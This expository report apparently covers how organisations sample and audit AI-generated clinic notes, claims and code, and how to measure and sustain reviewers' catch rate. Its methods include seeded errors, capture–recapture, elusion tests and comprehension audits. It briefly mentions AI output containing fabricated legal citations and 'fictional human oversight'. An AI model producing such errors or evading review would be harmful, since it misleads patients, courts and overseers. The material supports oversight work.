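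Clinic notes and replies to patients arrive one at a time, and holding them until they form a batch would make them useless. Dodge published a plan for this situation in 1943, designed for items coming off a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its two steps:

1. Check every item until *i* in a row are free of errors.
2. Then check only a random fraction *f*. As soon as one of these contains an error, go back to checking every item.

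With *i* = 100 and *f* = 1/10, reviewers read every record until they have seen 100 clean ones in a row, then one in ten. In the long run they read a share

*F* = *f* ÷ [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ]

of the records, and if they correct every error they meet, the residual error rate is *p*(1 − *F*). When 1% of records are faulty, they read 23% of them and leave a residual rate of 0.8%. When 5% are faulty, runs of 100 clean records are so rare that they read 95% and leave 0.3%. The worst average is about 1.1%, at an incoming rate near 2%.

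These are long-run averages, and the plan reacts more slowly than they suggest. If the error rate jumps to 5% while reviewers are reading one record in ten, an average of 200 records go by before they read a faulty one, and about nine other faulty records get through unread.

Missed errors weaken this plan by delaying the return to full checking and then making it easier to leave. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the records they read, a stream with a 5% error rate still has a rate of 2.9% after review. If they catch only 20%, they read just 23% of the records and the remaining error rate is 4.8%, hardly better than with no review.

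Returning to full checking after a single error also causes practical trouble. An office that receives 200 records a day, at 4.5 minutes each, needs an hour and a half of reviewing when it samples one in ten and 15 hours when it checks everything, and it has to find the extra reviewers on the day it finds the error. Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, later proposed a gentler version, in which reviewers return to full checking only if they find a second error within the next *k* sampled items, with *k* usually equal to *i*. An isolated error then doesn't trigger full checking, but reviewers react more slowly to a sudden deterioration, so in a third version they also check the next four items straight after the first error. Those four extra checks seem well worth the time for records, because errors in them often come in runs after something has changed.

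The limit of 1.1% assumes what engineers call statistical control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this as a constant chance of a defect, with each item independent of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, which in this example is 8.2%. Reaching that limit would take a process that makes only good records while reviewers check everything and only bad ones while they sample, which Hryniewicz describes as hardly realistic. Still, a vendor may well release a faulty update while reviewers are reading one record in ten.

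The same procedure works for whole batches instead of single items, and SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* describes this as skip-lot sampling.

### What changes when the items are records

Dodge and Romig advised inspectors not to mix pieces that were likely to differ in quality because of their materials or manufacturing conditions. ISO likewise tells users to apply its standard separately to each producer and each production process. For records, the conditions include the software version, template, kind of document and often the person whose speech or handwriting the software processes.

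A software update therefore ends the old batch. Suppose a batch of 3,000 notes includes 2,700 from an old version, 0.5% of them faulty, and 300 from a new version, 8% of them faulty. The overall error rate is 1.25%, and the mixed batch passes the tightened plan about 93% of the time. The sample contains only about a dozen notes from the new version, of which one is faulty on average. If the new version's output were sampled separately at the same sample size, it would almost certainly fail. The update should also cancel any reduced or skip-lot inspection that the old version had qualified for. All of this requires each record to be labeled with the version that produced it. A buyer may have to write that requirement into the contract, since vendors can update a hosted model without the customer noticing.

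Errors also cluster within a version, for instance because one doctor speaks quietly or one template inserts an examination that nobody carried out. A random sample of a finished batch remains valid despite this clustering, because each record still has the same chance of selection, but samples chosen for convenience become less informative. Suppose a reviewer reads 25 notes from each of five doctors, or 125 in total. If errors within a doctor's notes have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 125 notes provide about as much information as 37 random ones.

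A random sample can also miss a small cluster that matters. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 notes use a template that causes errors in half of them. A sample of 125 will include about four of these 100 notes on average. Dodge and Romig's remedy was a *stratified* sample, which takes a random subsample from each part of the batch in proportion to its size. In this case, that only guarantees about four notes from the template. It is better to take more notes from small or doubtful groups, such as 20 from the template and 105 from the rest.

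The organisation must then weight the results. If reviewers find ten faulty notes among the 20 from the template and none among the other 105, the raw rate is 10 in 125, or 8%. But the template accounts for only one note in thirty, so the estimate for the whole batch is 50% ÷ 30, or about 1.7%. The acceptance number of three no longer applies to the combined sample, so each group needs its own decision. In this case, it is sensible to hold the template's notes and judge the rest separately.

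### Severe errors and risky records

The standards sort defects into classes, each with its own limit, and ISO has a special provision for critical defects. A hospital might accept a batch with up to three minor errors in the sample but reject it for a single wrong dose.

Finding no severe errors in 125 records supports only the claim that fewer than 2.4% of the records in the batch contain one, or fewer than about 4% if reviewers catch 60% of such errors. To show that severe errors affect fewer than one record in 1,000, reviewers would need to check 2,995 records, practically the whole batch, and find none. Dodge and Romig accepted this limit from the start, writing that sampling might not be suitable for characteristics of vital importance where full inspection is feasible. If a single error of some kind is enough to injure a patient, reviewers should look for it in every record, perhaps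 with a short targeted check, and use sampling for other kinds of error.

Checking only records that look risky, such as those a checker has flagged or those from a new clinic, finds more errors per hour and is a good way to correct records, but it gives no error rate for the batch. In the earlier example of a checker, three in ten flagged records were faulty, so judging a batch on its flagged records would mean rejecting it every time. Accepting a bad batch is a more dangerous mistake. This can happen if the risk rules select the wrong records, because reviewers then find few errors and the organisation concludes that the batch is good.

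A reviewer with time for 200 records could read 125 drawn at random from the whole batch and 75 chosen for risk. They should correct the errors in both groups but count only those in the random group when deciding whether to accept the batch. A computer should make the random draw after the software has produced the batch, so that neither the vendor nor the reviewer can steer it towards short or easy records. The draw must also happen while the source material still exists.

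### Deming's objection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought most acceptance sampling was a waste of money. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he argued for inspecting either everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes this all-or-none rule as the cheapest policy under certain conditions.

The argument is a version of the earlier estimate of what a check is worth. If a check costs *k₁*, an uncorrected error causes *k₂* of damage and reviewers catch a share *h* of errors, checking breaks even at an error rate of *k₁* ÷ (*h* × *k₂*). The organisation should check every record if the error rate is above this level and none if it is below. If a check costs $3 and an uncorrected error causes $200 of damage, the break-even rate is 1.5% when reviewers catch every error and 2.5% when they catch 60% of errors.

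A statistical result from the 1940s strengthens the objection. If every record has the same independent chance of being faulty, the number of faulty records in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the batch. A bad sample is then due to chance and is no reason to reject the batch.

However, both arguments assume a stable process with a known error rate. Organisations don't have one when they have just bought a scribe or their vendor has just updated it. When batches differ in quality, a sample does provide information about the rest of its batch, and acting on that information can cost less than checking every record or none.

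In this example, nine batches in ten have an error rate of 0.5% and the tenth has 8%. Each batch has 3,000 records, and the costs are the same as above. The average error rate is 1.25%, below both break-even points, so an organisation that looked only at the average would check nothing. The table shows the average cost per batch, including the damage from errors that remain.

| Policy | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch 60% |
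|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Check everything | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| Sample 125, allow three errors, check the rest if the batch fails | $3,900 | $6,100 |

Sampling costs less here because it directs most of the reading to the bad batches, though reviewers' mistakes cancel much of the saving. With other invented figures, it could cost more. If every batch had the same 0.5% error rate, Deming would be right that checking nothing costs less, since the sample would only add expense.

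Deming did not object to all sampling of clerical work. Around 1960, he and Geoffrey wrote *On sample inspection in the processing of census returns* for the US Census Bureau. His practical objection still holds despite the reply, because inspection does nothing to stop the next batch from having the same errors. If a template keeps inserting examinations into telephone notes, somebody should fix the template. Once the error rate has been low and steady for a long time, an organisation can reasonably stop deciding whether to accept each batch, but it should keep reading a small random sample to find out when the rate changes.

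## Measuring how many errors reviewers miss

Review software usually logs how many records reviewers approve, how much they change and how long they take. None of these figures measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, though managers often treat them as evidence that the review works.

The number of corrections depends on both the error rate and the catch rate, so few edits can mean good drafts or careless reading. An edit also doesn't prove that the reviewer found the error. In Biro's experiment, physicians reworded faulty messages but left the fault in.

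Review times are no better at showing how many errors reviewers miss. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, but a doctor can spend that time polishing sentences. A shorter time doesn't prove that people are skimming, either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

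*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control without the substance. It suggests looking at how often reviewers escalate cases and how good their overrides are. Escalation counts have the same flaw as edit counts. Judging the overrides is more useful, but it covers only cases where a reviewer objected. Measuring the catch rate also requires knowing about the errors nobody objected to, and one way to do that is to plant errors for reviewers to find.

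### Threat image projection

A *seeded error* is a known error placed among real records to test whether reviewers find it. Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was about to introduce threat image projection (TIP), which adds prerecorded X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags.

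Airports typically add fictional threats to the images of 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a weapon and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it. The system records each hit and miss.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested what the scores are worth, using 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners at a European airport. Some images are much harder than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. It took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. More images help in a predictable way. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

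*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*],

so 200 images would give 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

Over the four years, screeners found more and more of the projected threats, and the scores became less reliable because most screeners scored near the top. It is impossible to tell from the data whether the screeners improved or learned to recognise images they had seen before, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

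The airport also sent auditors through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. Screeners with better TIP scores did better in these covert tests, but the average hit rate was 79%, lower than with TIP. A screener who scores 90% on projected images will therefore probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons. One likely reason is that projected images can look artificial, a problem that researchers anticipated early. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned an FAA comparison of screeners' performance on real and fictional threats.

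TIP is therefore better for comparing screeners, or one year with the next, than for measuring an absolute catch rate. Calculating a residual error rate requires the absolute rate, so it matters even more that errors seeded into records are realistic.

### Planting errors in records

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, starts with an independently established answer. The tester keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change in a second copy. For a clinic note, the tester would check the note against the recording, save the correct version, and then alter a dose or delete an allergy in the copy. Because there is only one change, the scorer knows exactly what the reviewer had to find.

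The organisation's own pilot is a good source of errors to copy into a test. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used a similar method to test whether scribes repeat interpreters' mistakes. The researchers wrote 20 errors, modelled on errors from earlier studies, into five Spanish and English consultations. But a pilot provides only errors that somebody noticed, so planted errors based on it will probably be too easy to catch. The test should also include some errors that a reviewer missed and somebody found later, because these are harder to catch.

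Before using seeded errors, the organisation can mix them with real ones and ask a colleague to pick out the fakes. If the colleague can tell them apart, the reviewers can too. For example, a dose changed in the treatment plan may stand out as a fake because the medication list still shows the original dose, unless the software's own errors also create such mismatches.

The worst outcome would be a test that puts a wrong dose in a patient's chart. The airport's second look at the bag suggests a safeguard. When a reviewer signs a seeded record, the system should withhold the signature, restore the original and ask the reviewer to check it. Until then, the system must keep the pharmacy, the billing office and other software from reading the seeded draft. Somebody who does no reviewing should keep the list of seeds and confirm every day that none remains. If the system can't guarantee all this,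 the organisation should test reviewers on copies in a separate queue, even though they may realise it is a test. For prescriptions, the separate queue is probably better anyway.

A seed counts as found only if the reviewer flags or corrects the planted error. The test also needs verified records with no errors, because a reviewer who flags everything will find every seed. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarms at the airport because the system gave only totals for rejected bags, and many of those were rejected under other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

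Where a checker decides which records people read, some seeds should be added before the checker runs. If it flags 80% of faulty records and reviewers catch 60% of those, together they catch 48%, but seeds placed only in the reviewers' queue would give a rate of 60%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) asks AI companies to measure the combined rate for AI agents that do research, whose work other AI systems monitor before people see it. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers. Medical laboratories, by comparison, face sanctions if they do not test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

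### How precise the result is

If reviewers find 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With an error rate of 5%, the residual error rate is then between 1.3% and 2.7%. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeds.

The margin of error accounts only for chance. It does not account for the possibility that seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones, or that reviewers pay more attention because seeding gives them more to find (the next section covers this prevalence effect).

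The average can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose the 50 seeds were 25 wrong statements, of which reviewers found 22, and 25 omissions, of which they found eight. If three-quarters of the software's real errors are omissions, the catch rate for real errors is

(0.25 × 88%) + (0.75 × 32%) = 46%,

well below the 60% that the raw score suggests.

Fifty seeds are too few to judge individuals. If five reviewers share them equally and one finds six of ten, the margin of error is 30 percentage points. A doctor who writes 16 notes a day, with seeds in 3% of them, would need about 208 working days to see 100 seeds. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results to get a large enough sample and allowing for the difficulty of each image. Most offices would therefore need to measure teams rather than individuals.

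### A blind second reader

A second person can look for the errors the software actually made. They should get the original draft and its source without the first reviewer's edits, which would bias them toward the first reviewer's judgments.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors in a set of records and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. Together they found 50. To estimate how many they both missed, the organisation can use *capture–recapture*, a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

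Here the first reviewer found 20 of the second reviewer's 30 errors, or two-thirds. If that reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, the 40 must be two-thirds of 60. In general,

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) ÷ errors in common.

There are about 60 errors, including ten that both reviewers missed. The first reviewer caught 67% of the errors and the second caught 50%. Chance alone could put the total between about 50 and 70, so the number that both missed could range from close to zero to 20.

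The method assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. That is rarely true of written records, where everyone notices a misspelt drug name but almost no one notices a missing symptom. Suppose there are 100 errors, half of them easy to find and half hard.

| | Number | First reviewer finds | Second reviewer finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 50 | 36 | 28 | 20 |
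| Hard errors | 50 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All errors | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The totals match those in the first example, so the formula again gives an estimate of 60 errors. But there are 50 undiscovered errors instead of ten, and the first reviewer's catch rate is 40%, not 67%. The reviewers catch many of the same easy errors, which makes it look as if they have found most of the errors.

Reviewers can also miss the same error when the stakes are high. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a legal filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those cases in an order that an appeals court later vacated.

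Other problems push the estimate up. If each reviewer also reports five false errors that the other doesn't, the formula gives 45 × 35 ÷ 20, or about 79, so somebody should confirm each reported error before counting it. The estimate will also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on medication and the other on symptoms, because they will find few of the same errors.

The second reader will find more of the hard errors if given more time and better source material, such as the recording when the first reviewer had only the transcript. Even then, the estimated total is best treated as a minimum if both readers have confirmed their findings and looked for the same things.

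### Sampling what reviewers approved

Reviewing every record twice takes a lot of time, and most of what the second reviewer reads will be sound. A faster option is to finish the first review, then check a random sample of the records that passed.

Lawyers call this an *elusion test*. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, and it may use software or search terms to find them among millions. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the test as a random sample of the documents that a party does not plan to produce or have people review. The share of relevant documents in the sample is an estimate of the share in that whole set.

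A court-appointed special master used the test in a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL over a fan worn around the neck. According to the law firm Sidley, the companies were "bitterly divided" over whether Deal Genius had handed over all its relevant emails. The decision on FindLaw describes an order of January 30, 2023 that required Deal Genius to sample its discarded documents, hand over any relevant ones, and disclose how many documents were discarded and how many were sampled. The discarded documents had to include those that people had read and rejected, as well as those the search terms had missed, so the order tested the reviewers too.

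For records, the equivalent of the discard pile is everything that reviewers approved unchanged or that a checker left unflagged. Suppose reviewers go through 10,000 records, correct 300 and approve the other 9,700. An auditor compares 400 of the approved records with their sources and finds eight faulty, or 2%. About 194 of the 9,700 are then likely to be faulty, and the catch rate is

300 ÷ (300 + 194) ≈ 61%.

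With only eight errors in the sample, the plausible range is wide, from about 44% to 78%.

The 2% means little by itself, because if reviewers had corrected only 20 records and left 2% of the rest faulty, their catch rate would be 9%. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* makes a similar objection in law, and recommends sampling from the documents that reviewers accepted as well as from the rejects. An organisation should likewise check some of the 300 corrected records, because a reviewer may have fixed one error and missed another, or changed something that was right.

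The auditor will miss errors too. If the auditor finds only 60% of the remaining errors, the sample contains about 13 faulty records instead of eight, and the reviewers' catch rate falls to 48%. Auditors should therefore have more time than ordinary reviewers and access to the best available source.

### Errors that come to light later

Complaints, appeals and corrections by later readers reveal real errors with little extra work. Each confirmed error is one that reviewers missed, and may be good material for a seeded test.

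Counts of successful appeals depend on somebody noticing the error and being able to object. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 claims from each of two groups of patients. In the first group, 20 patients appeal successfully. In the second, where fewer people have the time or can read the language of the denial letter, five do. A manager who counts successful appeals could conclude that the review is four times worse for the first group. Appeals might also fall because the insurer has made the form harder to find.

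People have had longer to report errors in older records, so a raw count of reported errors makes recent reviewing look better than it is. Comparing only the errors that surface within a fixed period after approval, such as 90 days, is fairer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record how people reviewed each piece of AI-generated research, how severe any defects were and how long they took to surface. A similar log for clinic notes or claims could show whether one kind of review misses more serious errors than another, though those errors may already have caused harm by then.

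Two surveys from 2026 suggest that errors often get past companies' controls, but neither measures the share of errors those controls catch. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives reported that internal audits had found AI errors that reached outsiders or the board. Yet 84% were at least somewhat confident in AI output that nobody had reviewed. The survey covered 2,272 professionals, including 847 executives. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* adds that the confidence question was about annual reports, and that 76% of staff below executive level were also at least somewhat confident.

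At least 10% of the executives must have given both answers, since the two shares add up to 110%. Both answers can be true, because a company can find one error in output that is mostly accurate. Workiva sells reporting software with audit features, so it has an interest in the result. The 26% could also rise because companies audit more, since a company that never audits AI output would report no errors.

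IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports that 80% of more than 3,200 executives surveyed in Europe and the Middle East said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. These incidents include data exposure and security breaches as well as wrong decisions, and they may have reached the board because staff properly reported them. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that the results are executives' own accounts, not an independent audit. Neither survey counted the faulty records or how many of them a person had approved.

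### Asking reviewers to explain what they approved

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. The people who approve that code may not understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing their understanding directly. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research or a software change, study it, and then question the people responsible for it in something like an oral examination.

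The people who approved the work must explain how it is designed, what it does and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. The auditor schedules the meeting at short notice so nobody has time to learn what they should have known when they approved the work. Together, they must be able to answer questions about every important aspect of the work. If they fail, any release that depends on the work is paused until they fix the problem.

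Auditing a random sample of approved projects can quickly detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of the projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Understanding work is different from finding its errors. A programmer may explain a change well and still have missed a bug in it. A clerk can spot a misread plot number without knowing anything about land law. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it.

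The same idea could work on a smaller scale for other records. Shortly after a denial, an auditor might ask the insurance examiner which facts in the file supported it. An examiner who never opened the file would struggle to answer. A doctor could answer most questions about a clinic note from memory of the visit, without having read the draft, so the auditor would have to ask what the note says and what the doctor changed.

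### Cost, bias and staff trust

The table compares the methods, using 4.5 minutes per record and, for the second reader, a 5% error rate with one error per faulty record.

| Method | Cost | Likely bias | Effect on staff trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 4 hours to review 50 seeded records, plus writing the seeds and building safeguards | Catch rate too high if seeds are too easy | Can feel like a trap |
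| Blind second reader | 90 hours to read 1,200 records containing 60 errors | Catch rate too high if both miss hard errors | Colleagues may resent checking one another |
| Sample of approved records | 30 hours for 400 records | Catch rate too high if the auditor misses errors | Usually mild if results cover the whole team |
| Complaints and appeals | Little beyond keeping a log | Misses errors that nobody can or will contest | Staff may become defensive |
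| Comprehension audit | Up to 90 minutes for each participant, plus preparation | Measures understanding instead of detection | Stressful, especially if jobs seem to be at risk |

How managers use the results affects trust at least as much as the method does. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. In an office, penalties would give reviewers a good reason to warn each other about seeded records, and the results would soon reflect how well they share information. Bodkin and colleagues want comprehension audits to have no effect on discipline or performance reviews. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney similarly advises companies to plant errors but share the results anonymously with the whole team.

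Staff should know in advance that tests take place, as the airport screeners did, but not which records are used. Managers still have to act if one reviewer seems to miss nearly everything. A few missed seeds justify a closer look at that person's ordinary work, but not a penalty.

An organisation that has never measured its catch rate can start by rechecking a sample of approved records, which uses real errors and needs no special software. But a sample can easily miss rare, serious errors. If one approved record in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, a sample of 400 will include none about two times in three, whereas a seeded test can include 50. If the same reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors but an estimated 55% of real errors of the same kinds, based on the sample, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot, and it is safer to plan on the lower figure.

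## Detecting and slowing the decline of checking over months

A team of reviewers that catches 80% of errors in January may catch far fewer by July, so an organisation cannot assume that a measured catch rate will stay the same. At least four processes can cause such a decline. They act over different lengths of time, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Process | Time scale | What happens |
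|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Minutes to hours | Detection falls during a long spell of watching for rare events |
| Prevalence effect | Dozens or hundreds of records | Reviewers miss a larger share of errors because errors are rare |
| Habituation | Weeks to months | Reviewers check less after seeing many records that seemed sound |
| Loss of skill | Months to years | Reviewers become worse at the work they are supposed to judge |

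### Within a shift

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth advised limiting such watches to 30 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research since then, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

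Unlike Mackworth's observers, people who check records can often set their own pace. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England at their own pace. The experts' rate of cancer detection did not fall over the course of 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They sped up from about 74 seconds a case to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. They may have done so well partly because they chose when to stop.

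A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues review found that radiologists' detection of cancers fell by 5% and their false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases of a session. Readers in both countries may have become more reluctant to recall women as the session went on, with a greater loss of cancer detection in Norway.

Tiredness within a session is unlikely to explain a catch rate that falls over months if reviewers can pause when they like. Reviewers who have to keep up with a queue are less protected from tiredness.

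### When errors become rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the prevalence effect, in which people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% just by making targets rarer. The paper combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

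Signal detection theory describes this with two numbers. Suppose each record strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and the reviewer flags those above some threshold. Let *d′* be the gap between the average faulty record and the average sound one, in standard deviations, and let *c* be the distance of the threshold above the midpoint between them. Then

catch rate = Φ(*d′* ÷ 2 − *c*)

false flag rate = Φ(−*d′* ÷ 2 − *c*),

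where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below *x*. With *d′* = 2 and the threshold at the midpoint, a reviewer catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of sound records. Raising the threshold to *c* = 0.83 cuts false flags to 3%, but it also cuts the catch rate to 57%, although the reviewer's eye for errors is as good as before.

Some of this shift is reasonable. If a share *p* of records is faulty and a missed error does *m* times as much harm as a false flag, the threshold that does the least harm is

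*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ (*m* × *p*)] ÷ *d′*.

With *m* = 19, the best threshold is 0 when 5% of records are faulty and 0.83 when 1% are. As the software improved from the first rate to the second, a reviewer who weighed the harms perfectly would go from catching 84% of errors to catching 57%, though the share of records with uncaught errors would still fall from 0.8% to 0.4%. A reviewer who treats misses and false flags as equally bad would catch only 32% of errors when 5% of records are faulty and 10% when 1% are. A threshold that suits rare errors becomes far too high if errors become common again.

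It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to records. In most of them, people looked for letters, weapons or tumours in pictures rather than reading prose. In the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues combined, targets were at least 25 percentage points more common in one condition than in the other, so the results give little guidance on what happens when the share of targets falls from 5% to 1%. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had usable data, and smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

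A higher threshold may also be only part of the explanation, since someone whose mind has wandered isn't applying any threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and they stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

### Approvals of AI-written code

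To detect habituation, researchers have to follow the same reviewers for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this with public data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI agents such as Copilot and Devin propose changes to a project, and a person approves each change, asks for revisions or just comments. The study covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such changes between January and July 2025, with 11,429 reviews in total.

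These reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, the average number of comments they attached to particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Individual approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

Approval of the agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not simply become more lenient about everything. The agents' changes did not get shorter either. When Yu and colleagues separated each reviewer's experience from the calendar date, experience accounted for nearly all of the rise. This is evidence against the idea that the agents improved for everyone at once, though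 experience and date are hard to separate because both increase together for any one reviewer. Programmers may also learn which tasks an agent does well and give it more of those.

Yu and colleagues interpret the fall in comments as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less, but better code would also attract fewer comments, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to say. The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes waiting time, so it does not show how long reviewers spent reading.

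A follow-up paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), looked for habituation in the wording of 10,104 review comments, which might have become vaguer or more repetitive if reviewers were paying little attention. Reviewers commented less often over time, but their comments stayed about as long, and four measures of wording, including variety of vocabulary and references to specific code, showed no steady decline. The paper used the same reviews as the earlier study, so its finding that approvals rose is not an independent replication.

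The follow-up also tested whether software could tell a reviewer's later comments from earlier ones. A simple classifier using the four measures did worse than always answering "late". A second, using a language model's numerical representation of the text, scored 0.74 on a standard accuracy measure (F1), against 0.71 for always answering "late". This small gain shows only that reviewers' comments change over time, which could happen because they move on to different projects. Yu, Liu and Zhang propose the method as a monitor for habituation, but these results don't show that it can detect habituation. They also found that changes in approval tended to come before changes in wording, so the wording would make a poor early warning.

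### What the scribe data show

Aslim and colleagues' study of Abridge, an AI scribe, used data on 1,868 physicians from May 2024 to November 2025. They estimate that physicians accepted 4.0 percentage points more of the AI's text after two to five months than in their first month, and 10.8 points more after six to twelve months. Yet in their graph, average acceptance jumps to 80–90% as soon as physicians get the scribe and stays in that range.

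The two results clash most clearly in primary care. The estimated increase is 30.5 points, but the graph for the same physicians starts at about 80–85%, which leaves room for a rise of at most about 20 points. The estimate and the graph must therefore measure different things. A likely reason is that the estimate includes months before physicians had the scribe and counts acceptance in those months as zero. It uses the same 27,639 monthly observations as another calculation, in which acceptance jumps by 80.7 points when physicians become eligible. If the estimate does include those earlier months, some of the apparent growth in acceptance may just be physicians starting to use the tool.

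The mix of notes being measured also changed, because acceptance was measured only on notes that physicians kept, and by six to twelve months they were 11.5 points more likely to keep one. The evidence that physicians accept more of each draft as they gain experience is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

A flat curve does not show that physicians kept checking, either. A wrong dose takes up one or two words in a note of several hundred, so physicians could stop catching wrong doses altogether without changing the acceptance rate by even one percentage point.

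### Earned trust or neglect

Reviewers who approve more may be right to do so. The main coding agents in Yu's data all received updates during 2025, and Aslim and colleagues report that Abridge's speech recognition has improved since an earlier assessment. If a tool's output has improved, a reviewer who checks it as closely as before would approve more of it.

Neither research team measured the true error rate over time, so neither can tell whether reviewers checked less because the drafts were reliable or because the reviewers had become careless. To tell the difference for its own reviewers, an organisation needs to measure the error rate of drafts before review and the share of those errors that reviewers catch, using the same method each time.

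| Error rate | Catch rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Reviewers approve more because there is less to find |
| Falls | Falls | The software has earned some trust, but the review has weakened |
| Steady | Falls | Reviewers have stopped checking as closely |

A second reader can estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of unedited drafts with their source material each month, using one fixed standard. For code, Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest that the cleanest test would be to count defects found after a change is added to a project. The count should cover the same length of time for early and late approvals.

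Two experiments could separate changes in the reviewers from changes in the software. An organisation could randomly assign the same month's records to new and long-serving reviewers, so that both groups face the same error rate. It could also save a set of drafts from the software's first month, verify them, and test reviewers on half of them straight away and on the other half six months later. Because both halves come from the same month, a lower catch rate on the second would suggest that the reviewers' checking had declined. The second experiment works best with records that reviewers can judge from a file, since a doctor would not remember a visit from six months ago.

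### Losing the skill to check

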